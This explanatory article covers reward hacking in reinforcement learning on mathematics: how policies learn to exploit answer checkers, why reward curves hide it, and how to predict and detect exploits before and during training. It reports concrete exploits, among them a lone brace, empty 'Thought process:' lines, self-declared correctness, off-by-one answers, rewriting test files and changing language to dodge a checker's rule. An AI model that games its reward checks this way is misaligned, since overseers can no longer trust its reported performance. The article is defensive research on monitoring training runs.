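# Detecting newly learned exploits of the answer checker during long reinforcement learning runs on mathematics

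## How a policy comes to exploit its answer checker, and why the reward curve does not show it

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose results a program can check. Mathematics suits it well because each problem comes with a known final answer, which an automatic checker can compare with the final answer in the model's solution. Solutions that pass earn a reward, and training makes the model more likely to write solutions like them. The method spread after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on checker errors, describes RLVR as the basis of most open reasoning models.

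Answer checkers make mistakes, and some of these mistakes follow patterns that a model can learn to exploit. When it does, the average reward rises while the model gets no better at mathematics, and sometimes much worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. Reward also rises in a healthy run, so an engineer can't tell the two apart just by seeing the curve go up.

### One step of training

The model being trained is usually called the policy. At each training step, it writes several complete responses to each problem in a batch, and these differ because it samples its words at random. The prompt usually asks for the final answer inside a LaTeX box. A small program extracts the boxed answer and passes it, along with the reference answer, to the training verifier, the program or model that decides whether the two match. The verifier returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the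 training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make rewarded responses more probable.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, ran this loop on a 1.5-billion-parameter model in runs of 300 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight responses per problem. Each step produced 256 rewards of 0 or 1, and a reward curve plots their average at each step.

In the same setup, when a response has no box, the extraction step passes its last 1,000 characters to the verifier instead. A response that consists of a single brace therefore reaches the verifier unchanged.

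### Three kinds of verifier and what they get wrong

A verifier can err in two directions. It can reject a correct response (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive).

Rule-based verifiers use hand-written rules to strip the formatting from an answer, parse the expression, and test whether it equals the reference. Their errors are mostly rejections of correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of three popular rule-based verifiers on the output of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they rejected 14% of the correct responses on average. For example, a verifier may reject "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours". The problem gets worse as policies get stronger and write longer, more varied answers, so many teams now add a language model as the verifier.

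A generative verifier is a language model that reads the answer and the reference, writes out some reasoning, and ends with a verdict. A discriminative verifier is a language model that outputs the verdict directly. Huang and colleagues tested a range of both types with 13 kinds of worthless answer on 471 problems. One generative verifier accepted 77.9% of the answers that simply asserted their own correctness. The two discriminative verifiers, from the xVerify family, accepted at most about 1% on the patterns in the main comparison. The researchers suspect that generative verifiers are more vulnerable because a misleading answer can steer their intermediate reasoning, though they did not isolate that cause.

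Larger and newer models are not consistently better at rejecting worthless answers. Lyu and colleagues used the same prompt to audit two Qwen models released in 2026. The one with 27 billion parameters accepted almost no worthless strings, while the one with 35 billion accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of problems.

Here is what such answers look like:

- `{` and nothing else. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned for the job accepts it on 63% of problems, by the count of Lyu and colleagues, and the policy in Huang's own training run did find it.
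- `Thought process:` with no thoughts after it. The same verifier accepts this on 61%.
- An empty response. Gupta and Joshi cite training runs that ended with the policy writing little else.
- `12001` where the reference is 12000. This one gets past a rule-based checker: Gupta and Joshi report an audit of a cascade of rules that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more.

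### Why a rare exploit gets a large push

Most of this training uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), or a close variant. GRPO does not use the raw reward. It takes all the responses to one problem as a group, and gives each response an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage pushes the probability of that response up, a negative one pushes it down, and the size sets how hard.

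If the verifier accepts one response in a group of eight, the mean reward is 0.125, the standard deviation is 0.331, and the accepted response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, about 2.6. If it accepts six of the eight, the mean is 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.433, and each accepted response gets (1 − 0.75) / 0.433, about 0.58. In general, if a fraction *a* of the group passes, an accepted response gets √((1 − a)/a) and a rejected one gets −√(a/(1 − a)). *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) contains the short proof.

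| Accepted, out of 8 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

These figures use the population standard deviation. Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which gives 2.47 instead of 2.65 and 0.54 instead of 0.58. The derivation in *SPPO* (2026) shows that the difference fades in large groups. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) describes how, in general, GRPO weights successes heavily where the policy rarely succeeds and mainly penalises failures where it usually succeeds.

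That is sensible when every accepted response is correct, but on a hard problem it can also strongly reinforce an exploit. Suppose the policy solves a problem 5% of the time. In about two groups out of three, all eight responses fail, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the problem. If one response then happens to be a lone "{" and the verifier accepts it, its advantage is 2.65, the same as a real solution would have received. On a problem that the policy already solves six times in eight, the same response gets an advantage of 0.38 if the verifier accepts it and −1.73 if it does not.

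A verifier accepts a given exploit only some of the time, so the exploit's average advantage also matters. If the verifier accepts the exploit with probability *f* and accepts a fraction *a* of all responses to the problem, this average is roughly (f − a)/√(a(1 − a)). For the exploit "Thought process:", which the verifier accepts 61% of the time, the average advantage is about +1.0 on hard problems, where the verifier accepts 20% of all responses. On easy problems, where it accepts 65%, the average advantage is about −0.1, so training weakly suppresses the exploit.

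Lyu and colleagues saw this split when they ran 12 pairs of training runs that were identical except for the problems, which were hard for the policy in one run and easy in the other. In seven pairs an exploit took hold on the hard problems and not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Early in training the exploitable verifiers accepted 19% to 23% of responses on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones, so the advantage of an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large on the hard ones. (The match with the 2.6 in the group of eight is a coincidence.) The hard and easy problems also came in different proportions from two source datasets, which may have contributed to the difference. The researchers had planted the exploits beforehand with a short round of fine-tuning, because the original policy almost never produced them. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses fell into any of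 the 14 families they were tracking. The experiments don't show whether a longer run or a larger policy would find these exploits unaided.

### Exploits and random checker error

A verifier's false-positive rate alone is not enough to predict how much it will harm a run. A verifier with a 20% rate may do almost no harm or may ruin the run. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Errors are random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the response is correct. They are systematic if that chance also depends on the problem or on what the response contains, such as a keyword or a format.

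If a verifier accepts one wrong response in five at random, a wrong response earns 0.2 on average, however it is worded, and a correct one earns 1. The policy can then raise its reward only by being right more often, so training is noisier and slower but still favors correct answers. One study in the survey by Gupta and Joshi flipped the rewards on 40% of the problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72% on a standard mathematics test, against 76% with clean rewards. However, a different model of similar size collapsed with 30% flipped.

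A systematic false positive becomes an exploit if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Egashira and colleagues built several such false positives into an otherwise perfect verifier for decimal sums, and trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters for 500 steps. One version accepted any response that contained the word "Certainly". The policy learned to open with "Certainly!" and then mostly did the sum properly, but its accuracy levelled off early because, as the table above shows, once the verifier accepts every response in a group, every advantage is zero and the policy has nothing left to learn from. Another version accepted any response that contained "python", and the policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output. Gupta and Joshi put the resulting accuracy at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean verifier.

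The verifier's error rate at the start of the run was a poor guide to how the policy would turn out. In another variant, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the true one, on either side. When the researchers kept only one side of that zone, the verifier made fewer mistakes at the start but the policy ended up worse, probably because accepting errors on only one side trained it to overshoot or undershoot.

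Some systematic false positives never become exploits, because the policy cannot learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe a programming run in which incomplete tests inflated the reward by eight points, yet the amount of wrong code that passed did not grow over 800 steps, and accuracy on fresh problems did not suffer. By contrast, Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, found that realistic bugs in mathematics checkers let through structured regions of wrong answers, and that even simple optimisers exploited those regions to get high reward with low correctness.

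### When reward and correctness part

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when the reward can rise while correctness falls. Their bookkeeping is simple. Call the probability that the verifier accepts a response *a*. Assume for now that it never rejects a correct one. Then

a = c + h

where *c* is the probability of a correct response and *h* the probability of a hacked one, meaning wrong but accepted. The hacked share, q = h/a, is the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. The average reward estimates *a*, and it would be the same for any split between *c* and *h*. If acceptance goes from 40% to 70% while the hacked share goes from 10% to 60%, the reward curve gains 30 points and correctness drops from 36% to 28%.

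Since c = a(1 − q), correctness gains from rising acceptance and loses from a rising hacked share. It falls at any moment when

a × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of a)

If the checker accepts 50% of answers, 20% of those accepted answers are hacked, and the reward is rising by one point per step, correctness falls when the hacked share rises by more than 1.6 points per step. If the hacked share rises more slowly than that, the policy gets better at both mathematics and cheating, which is one reason a run can look fine on real problems for a while.

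The second result concerns when the hacked share grows at all. Moya and colleagues treat training as a smooth climb, in which the parameters always move in the direction that raises acceptance fastest. For each kind of response there is an average direction in parameter space that would make it more probable. Write G for the direction that favours correct responses, H for hacked ones and N for rejected ones. The hacked share grows exactly when

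(H − G) · (G − N) + q |H − G|² > 0

The second term, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, is never negative. Hacked responses contribute to the reward signal in proportion to their share, so training pushes harder towards them as they become more common. The first term, which they call leakage, can have either sign. It is positive when the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacked responses over correct ones. This could happen if the verifier is more likely to accept responses with a confident, tidy final line. The policy would learn to write such lines as it learns to answer correctly, and hacked responses would have them even more often than correct ones.

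In the simplest case, one problem with one response of each kind and a separate parameter for each, the first term equals −1 and |H − G|² equals 2. The hacked share then grows only if it already exceeds one half. Real networks share parameters between responses, which changes the threshold. In a small simulation by the same researchers, when the hacked share started at 30%, it grew, and correctness first improved and then declined. When it started at 10%, correctness and reward both improved. No single hacked share is safe in general, and the condition can change sign as the policy changes.

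They also tested a real language model, though a tiny one with half a billion parameters. The task was to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a correct ending and an incorrect beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. They had staged this result by first training the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were hacks, so it shows that near-perfect reward can coexist with near-zero correctness, but not how often this happens.

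### Two worlds with the same log

Moya and colleagues proved that, without further knowledge, no monitor can reliably detect an exploit of the answer checker from the data that the run produces, including the average reward, the individual responses, the probabilities and the gradients.

A monitor that reads only the training log cannot reliably detect when the verifier accepts wrong answers. Suppose two hypothetical runs have the same verifier, problems, starting policy and random seeds, and differ only in that every accepted response is correct in the first run, while some are wrong in the second. At the first step, both runs draw the same problem, sample the same response and receive the same reward. The update depends only on these things, so the policies stay identical, and by induction the logs match at every step, including the gradients. The monitor must therefore give the same output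 for both runs, which is either a false alarm in the first or a missed detection in the second. Randomizing the monitor does not help, because its detection rate then equals its false-alarm rate.

Knowing that some accepted responses are hacks is not enough to identify them either. If we swap the labels in the second world, so that every correct accepted response becomes a hack and every hack becomes correct, the log does not change. Any guess about a particular accepted response is therefore right in one version and wrong in the other. For the same reason, no correction computed from the log alone can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses.

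Anyone who reads a log entry in which the verifier accepted "{" against a reference of 42 knows that something is wrong, because a brace is not a number. Moya and colleagues allow for this. They show only that no guarantee holds across every conceivable assignment of right and wrong, including absurd ones in which "{" is a correct answer. The reader rules those out using knowledge of mathematics that did not come from the rewards.

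The result assumes that the verifier and the mix of problems stay the same throughout the run and that no other information about correctness enters training. The argument about identical logs works for any training procedure that uses only the log and random choices, including GRPO, so the result does not depend on the smooth-climb idealisation. The growth condition holds exactly only for the idealised climb and leaves out GRPO's group scaling.

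The assumption that the verifier never rejects a correct response is false for real checkers, as the 14% figure shows. Dropping it does not help the monitor, because reward can then also rise when a policy learns to avoid having its correct answers rejected. Egashira and colleagues trained policies against a verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English. One policy switched to Chinese, and another padded its responses with repeated English words until the language detector misfired. Part of the resulting rise in reward came from getting past the language rule, although the verifier had not accepted any wrong answers. A jump in reward can thus mean better mathematics, an exploit, or a policy that has learned which format the verifier accepts.

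A detector therefore needs either a second opinion on correctness or an assumption about what hacked responses look like. The second opinion can come from a stricter checker, from people who read accepted responses (Moya and colleagues feed such labels back into training as a correction), or from planted problems that no honest answer can pass. The assumption might be that hacked responses are short or skip the reasoning. Such assumptions are easy to test on every response and work very well for detecting a lone brace, but they miss the answer 12001, which can follow a full page of ordinary working.

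## Before the run: estimating which exploit will appear first and when

A detector that looks for known features of hacked responses needs a list of those features. Engineers can draw up much of that list before training starts, because the training verifier and the starting policy already exist. Feeding worthless answers to the verifier shows which ones it accepts, and sampling the policy shows which of them it already writes occasionally. These two measurements rank the candidate exploits and give a rough estimate of when the first will appear. They determine which patterns to log from the first step and how often to check for them. Some exploits in the experiments below took hold at step 40, so checking every 100 steps would have caught them far too late.

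### Exposure

GRPO can only reinforce a pattern that the policy samples and the verifier accepts, so Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates. If a training step has N responses, the policy produces a pattern with probability *p*, and the verifier accepts it with probability *f*, then

exposure = N × p × f

This is the expected number of rewarded responses per step that use the pattern. The procedure runs as follows.

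1. List the candidate patterns. Lyu and colleagues used 14 families of worthless answer, 13 of them from the collection of Huang and colleagues, and chose one representative string for each. They also wrote a rule-based detector per family, which flags a response only if the pattern dominates it.
2. Measure *f*. Submit each string as the answer to a few hundred problems (471 in their case) and count the acceptances. The prompt, the decoding settings and the answer extraction must be the ones that training will use. Testing the exact string matters, because its acceptance rate can differ from its family's average by up to 67 percentage points.
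3. Measure *p*. Sample the checkpoint that will enter reinforcement learning on the training problems and run the detectors over its responses. They drew 16 responses to each of 250 problems, 4,000 in all, which is about 5% of what one of their runs generates.
4. Multiply, and record the ranking before training.

Suppose a step has 256 responses and the verifier accepts a pattern 60% of the time. If the policy produces the pattern in 0.5% of its responses, the exposure is 256 × 0.005 × 0.6, or 0.77 rewarded responses per step. If it produces the pattern in 4% of its responses, the exposure is 6.1.

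The detectors never flag a response that contains a non-empty boxed answer or real mathematical work. That keeps false alarms near zero, but it also limits the published list to crude exploits.

### How well exposure predicted the first exploit

To teach the policy the patterns, Lyu and colleagues took 2,000 of its own correct answers, replaced some with pattern strings, and fine-tuned the policy on the resulting set. Each family of patterns made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three seeds so that every family appeared at every share. Because a family's share was unrelated to how readily a verifier accepts it, the researchers could separate the effect of frequency from the effect of acceptance.

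They then trained the policy 36 times for 300 steps each. Twenty-four core runs covered every combination of four verifiers, hard or easy problems, and three seeds. Nine runs used three other verifiers on hard problems, and three control runs started from a policy with nothing planted. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 evaluation problems twice. Onset was the first of two consecutive checks at which the share of responses that were wrong but accepted, and belonged to one family, was at least five percentage points higher than at the start.

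An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 runs, always on hard problems. The table compares exposure with simpler predictors. The last column gives the AUROC, the probability that a pattern that took hold scores higher than one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Predictor | Named the first exploit, out of 12 runs | AUROC, core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| Acceptance rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
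| Frequency alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Verifier's accuracy on ordinary responses | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

Acceptance rate alone separates the dangerous patterns from the harmless ones fairly well, because verifiers reject most of these strings almost every time. It is much worse for predicting which exploit will appear first. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploit to appear had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest frequency, but it did have the highest product of the two. The verifier's ordinary accuracy did not help with prediction. On hard problems, a fine-tuned verifier with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three seeds, while the model it was fine-tuned from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in one.

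The 33 runs with planted patterns started from only three policies, so they are not fully independent. Lyu and colleagues partly addressed this with six more runs, each started from a different checkpoint. In each run they planted two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total, chosen so that exposure predicted that one would win and acceptance or frequency alone predicted the other. They recorded their predictions beforehand, and the pattern predicted by exposure won in all six runs.

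The timing was also fairly regular. Before onset, each exploit in the main runs had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses. If an exploit needs a few hundred rewards to establish itself, a pattern that earns them twice as fast should arrive in half the time. The line fitted to the 12 first onsets is close to that:

onset step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

The 90% window runs from about half the predicted step to just under twice that step. For the pattern with an exposure of 6.1, the formula predicts onset at step 43, with a window of 23 to 81. For the pattern with an exposure of 0.77, it predicts onset at about step 370, after the end of a 300-step run. In all six two-pattern runs, onset fell inside the window but came early, at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step, so it is safer to expect onset before the predicted step.

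In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. Of the 21 hard-problem runs with planted patterns, 13 had at least one pattern above that level, and 12 of those had an exploit. The 1.92 threshold comes from runs of 300 steps and would presumably be lower for a longer run.

Exposure does miss the effect of difficulty. On easy problems, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 stayed flat. The verifiers accepted most of the high-exposure patterns there about as often as they accepted an average response, so these patterns gained little advantage. Lyu and colleagues therefore tried a second score, the frequency times the average advantage from the previous section:

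p × (f − a) / √(a(1 − a))

Here *a* is the share of the starting policy's responses that the verifier accepts. This raised the AUROC on the core runs from 0.974 to 0.993. The sign of the score is a useful screen, since a pattern with *f* below *a* should shrink. Training sets usually mix difficulties, and an average over the whole set can hide a group of hard problems where *f* is well above *a*. The score is therefore worth computing separately for problems that the policy rarely, sometimes and usually solves, although Lyu and colleagues tested only two such pools.

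### Later exploits and patched verifiers

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts the first exploit but is little use for predicting the next one. In six runs, another pattern rose after the first. In one of them, the verifier accepted 61% of answers that cited an "advanced algorithm" as their authority and 90% of answers that declared themselves correct and referred vaguely to theorems. The first pattern took hold at step 50. The second followed at step 70 and had replaced the first by step 300, although its exposure before training was only 0.89.

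A later exploit can displace the first because the advantage is measured relative to the group. Once the first exploit fills most of each group, the group's acceptance rate approaches the exploit's own rate of 61%, and its average advantage approaches zero. A pattern with 90% acceptance then has an average advantage of about +0.6. In all six runs the later pattern had the higher acceptance rate. However, a pattern can take over only if the policy still produces it. In a sister run with the same two patterns, the policy had stopped producing the better-accepted one by then, and the first exploit remained dominant. An engineer should therefore log every pattern with a high acceptance rate, even if its exposure looks negligible.

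Blocking a single exploit does little to delay exploitation. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. When they blocked the pattern that had originally won, another replaced it, and the first onset came only 10 and 20 steps later. Exposure correctly predicted the new winner in three of the four runs. In the fourth, it predicted a fake system notice, which did not become more common. The verifier accepted the notice on 30% of problems, barely more than the 26% for ordinary responses.

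### Finding patterns that nobody has listed

An exposure estimate covers only the patterns on the list. For a rule-based verifier, fuzzing can extend the list by automatically generating many wrong answers from recipes and recording which ones the verifier accepts.

Ray's *Before the Model Learns the Bug* describes a workable way to search for exploits before the run. Its fuzzer starts from problems with known answers and applies mutations, such as mentioning the right number early and then concluding something else, leaving out the final-answer marker, or changing the value slightly. It runs the training verifier and a stricter one on each case, keeps the cases that only the training verifier accepts, and mutates those again. On a deliberately buggy mathematics checker, these made up 51% of all cases at first and 100% after one round of further mutation. The same set-up was used to compare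 repairs. The buggy checker accepted 83% of wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut that to 23%, checking for contradictory answers made no further difference, and tightening the numerical tolerance removed the rest.

Ray also ran the fuzzer on the open-source checker math-verify, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong cases. In all ten, the right value appeared somewhere in the prose without being stated as the final answer. Whether that counts as a bug depends on what the training set-up extracts before calling the checker.

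A related method needs no second verifier. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote about 5,000 reference answers with 43 fixed transformations. Each transformation is designed either to preserve the meaning or to change it, so the correct verdict is known without labelling. Three of the four mathematics checkers tested rejected every answer that was off by one. The fourth is the cascade that accepts 12001 for 12000, because it allows a relative error of 0.01%. You can't tell from its overall acceptance rate for such answers, 16%, that the errors start abruptly at 10,000. Xin also counted crashes separately from rejections, which is worth copying because a checker that crashes on every input of some kind would otherwise appear to have a false-positive rate of zero.

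*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that auditing the verifier without the policy can predict the general outcome of a run. The study degraded an exact verifier for rule-compliance tasks in seven ways, measured each version's errors on generated test cases, and then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each version. The direction and selectivity of the errors predicted which of four kinds of outcome a run would have. Predicting the particular exploit is harder, as acceptance alone gave six correct guesses out of 12. Ray's fuzzer finds a hole in the buggy mathematics checker in at most four queries, but it draws on a fixed pool of templates and uses no language model. It supplies candidate exploits and their acceptance rates, but estimating how often the policy will try them still requires sampling the policy.

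### Exploits that work on few problems or many

Multiplying an exploit's average frequency by its average acceptance rate can underestimate how often it is rewarded, as off-by-one answers show. Suppose that 5% of the problems have references of 10,000 or more, where the checker accepts these answers, and that the policy misses by exactly one on 2% of its responses to those problems and on 0.1% of its responses to the rest. The average frequency is about 0.2% and the average acceptance rate is 5%, which gives 0.025 rewarded responses per step of 256. The correct figure is 256 × 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.26, ten times as high, because the policy makes the mistake much more often on problems where the checker accepts it. Multiplying *p* and *f* for each problem and then averaging avoids this error.

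This overlap between the policy's errors and the verifier's also affects how training proceeds. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied this effect on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with 100 possible answers, a task small enough to compute exactly. The verifier accepted the correct product and exactly one wrong answer per problem, so the false-positive rate stayed fixed while the study varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

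The policy uses the same parameters for every problem, so when one problem rewards a wrong answer, the update makes that answer more likely on other problems too. Every problem where the verifier rejects the answer makes it less likely. With GRPO in groups of eight, the hacked share started at about 13%. It fell by 10 percentage points when each wrong answer worked on a single problem and rose by 66 points when one wrong answer worked on all of them. It stayed level when one wrong answer worked on about 27% of the problems. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the change no longer depended on how many problems accepted the same wrong answer.

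Their analysis suggests that a wrong answer spreads when the share of its probability that falls on problems where the checker accepts it exceeds the policy's overall pass rate. The share is weighted by how strongly the problems influence each other. For an answer like a lone brace, which a policy might write equally often on any problem, this means comparing *f* with *a*, as in the score of Lyu and colleagues. The pass rate rises during training, so an exploit can grow at first and shrink later.

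Some repairs help far more than others. Li and colleagues compared two patches that removed the same number of errors from the verifier. The first removed a wrong answer that worked on every problem, and the second removed scattered wrong answers. The first patch left the policy 8 points more accurate than the second at one learning rate and 38 points more accurate at a higher one. Reward was at least 0.97 with either patch, so no one could have told from the reward curve which patch was in place.

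The network in these experiments has about 100,000 parameters, and whether rarely accepted answers became less or more common depended on the step size. A shared error in these experiments is the same string each time, so the results cannot show whether training would similarly spread a habit that produces different strings, such as answering 12001 for 12000 and 50001 for 50000.

### Exploits that arrive with the fine-tuning data

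Ordinary fine-tuning data can also plant patterns by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic game where they had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote its expression in one Python file, and the test was in another. Because the model could edit both files, it could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the test.

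Researchers generated 16,000 worked examples with OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed the test, a common way to clean such data. About 1.2% of the 15,599 that remained were cheats, because the filter used the same test that the cheats had defeated. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. The researchers then used the filtered examples to fine-tune the models that had not learned to cheat, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Cheating in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B began rising within 100 steps and peaked at 80% to 90%. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

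In a further test with three small models, the researchers fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. In every model, cheating started most slowly with the 5% set. One model reached about 80% cheating with all three sets, while another levelled off at 19% with the 5% set and at roughly half with the other two. This difference between model families fits EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which found that Qwen 3 models tended not to carry cheating from one coding problem to others, while OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models did so much more readily.

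The fine-tuning data also affected the type of cheat. The contaminated 7-billion-parameter model overrode the test, while a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number to one it could reach. Reading the accepted but wrong examples in a fine-tuning set is therefore a way to predict the first exploit. When Khalifa and colleagues used an exact check to remove such examples before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero for the whole run and the policy solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any condition. The data only has to be filtered once, so a reference checker too slow for use during training may still be practical.

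Some mathematics verifiers accept a lone brace as an answer, so answer matching does have loopholes, contrary to the view that led Khalifa and colleagues to choose a coding task. Editing a test file differs from fooling an answer checker, so the 1.2% is a general warning about contamination and does not give a threshold for mathematics.

### Rare patterns and runs of thousands of steps

Without planted or inherited patterns, exposure starts very low. The untouched policy of Lyu and colleagues wrote patterns from the 14 families so rarely that their combined exposure would be below 0.03 even if the verifier accepted every one. None of the three controls had an exploit in 300 steps. The study therefore shows that exposure ranks known patterns once a policy produces them at a measurable rate. It does not show how a policy reaches that rate on its own, or that the first natural exploit would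 be among the patterns listed in advance. In the main runs, the planted strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than any normal data set would contain.

A run of several thousand steps might reach exploits that a 300-step run never does. At 0.028 rewarded responses per step, 300 steps yield about eight rewards and 10,000 steps yield about 280, which is within the range of reward counts that preceded onset in the experiments. This extrapolation assumes that a pattern rewarded once every 36 steps stays equally frequent between rewards, which may not hold, since Lyu and colleagues found that planted strings decay unless the verifier accepts them.

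There is evidence that policies find exploits unaided. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 5 of 10 seeds collapsed, mostly onto empty responses, when trained against a verifier that returned only yes or no. The collapses locked in within about 170 steps. Since only half the seeds collapsed, chance plays a large part in whether a given run finds the exploit.

Prime Intellect's post *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) concludes that no exploit is too rare for a model to learn. The AI company's researchers asked a 1-billion-parameter model for stories about an ancient forest, secretly rewarded one particular word, and counted the training steps until half of the stories contained it.

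| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

From "copper" to "forgotten" the starting frequency grows 25-fold but the time shrinks only fourfold, whereas the one-over-exposure rule predicts a 25-fold drop. That looks more like exponential growth, where halving a pattern's starting frequency adds a few steps. In a long run, a pattern 100 times rarer would take 100 times as long under the one-over-exposure rule, but perhaps 20 to 35 steps longer under exponential growth. However, Lyu and colleagues tried a growth formula on their own 14 onsets, and it tracked them a little less closely than exposure did (a rank correlation of 0.73 against 0.84, ignoring signs).

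I would not lean hard on either rule for a rare pattern.

Prime Intellect's learning rate was 100 times that of Lyu and colleagues, which may explain part of the difference. Its starting frequencies are also all multiples of 1/640, which suggests that "Tuesday" appeared once in 640 stories. A frequency estimated from one occurrence could easily be off by a factor of three.

The two studies also disagree about easy tasks. In other experiments by Prime Intellect, the hidden word spread in 38 steps when the visible task was out of reach, 47 steps when it was so easy that the model had nothing left to gain, and 77 steps when it was moderately hard. But in those experiments the hidden word earned a bonus on top of the task reward. A verifier that returns 0 or 1 gives an exploit no more reward than a correct answer, so easy problems offer some protection. A team that adds bonuses for format or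 length to the verifier's reward may lose that protection.

A longer run also needs a larger sample before training. If a pattern is absent from 4,000 responses, its frequency is below 0.075% with 95% confidence, so at 256 responses per step its exposure is at most 0.19 rewards per step. That is under 60 rewards over 300 steps, but up to 576 over 3,000 steps, which is enough for the model to learn the exploit. If an exploit needs about 300 rewards and its rate stays constant, ruling it out takes a sample that doesn't contain it and is roughly 1% of the number of responses the run will generate. That is 7,680 responses for 3,000 steps and 25,600 for 10,000. If the rate grows exponentially, even those samples would be too small.

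For a fixed string, calculating the probability that the policy writes exactly that string takes less compute than estimating its frequency by sampling. When Lyu and colleagues used this probability instead of the sampled frequency, the AUROC was practically unchanged at 0.976. Dividing the log-probability by the string's length lowered the AUROC to 0.543, close to chance, because it favors short repetitive strings.

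Most subtle exploits don't correspond to one fixed string. EleutherAI used importance sampling to estimate the rate of rare coding exploits. They started the model's reasoning with a few words that lead towards an exploit, let the model continue, and weighted each success by how likely the model was to write those opening words itself. Early in training, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low, because most early exploits came from innocent reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code, which the suggestive openings missed. The trend in the estimates still predicted perfectly, from the first few checkpoints, which exploits would later exceed a 10% rate. But the test was easy, because most of the negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data. The training was also fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

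### From the estimates to a logging schedule

Rule-based detectors use little enough compute to run on every training response, but a single step contains too few responses to track a rare pattern. At a frequency of 0.5%, a step of 256 responses contains 1.3 matches on average, and the count will vary between zero and four by chance. Pooling ten steps gives about 13 matches with a standard deviation of 3.6, so a doubling of the frequency stands out.

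The predicted onset sets the longest safe interval between checks. With an exposure of 6.1, the predicted window begins at step 23, and pooling data over ten steps gives two readings before then. If the highest exposure is 0.77, checking every 50 steps would be enough at the start, provided someone shortens the interval when any count starts to rise.

Both factors drift during the run, because the policy's frequencies change with every update and the verifier receives answers unlike those in the audit. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that works without reference answers and correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. The training log shows how many responses matched each pattern and how many of those the verifier accepted, so recomputing *p*, *f* and *a* from it every few dozen steps takes no extra sampling or verifier calls.

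## Scoring the same responses with a stricter checker

Counting known patterns in the training log misses every exploit that nobody has listed. A reference checker can catch those because it tests whether the answer is right, whatever the response looks like. It is a stricter or more compute-intensive program or model that rescores a sample of the training responses but never sets the reward. When the training verifier accepts more and more responses that the reference checker rejects, either the policy has found an exploit or the reference checker has started to make mistakes.

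If the reference checker isn't used to compute rewards, training doesn't directly reward the model for exploiting the checker's flaws. Using it for some of the rewards is one way to repair a run, but this loses part of that protection.

### The procedure and its four counts

1. Save each training response with its problem, its step, the extracted answer and the training verifier's verdict.
2. At a fixed interval, draw a sample of, say, 1,000 responses.
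3. Give the same responses to the reference checker, together with the correct answers.
4. Sort the responses by the two verdicts and record all four counts.
5. Compare the counts with those for the starting policy.

Suppose step 4 gives these counts:

| | Reference checker accepts | Reference checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Training verifier accepts | 480 | 20 |
| Training verifier rejects | 50 | 450 |

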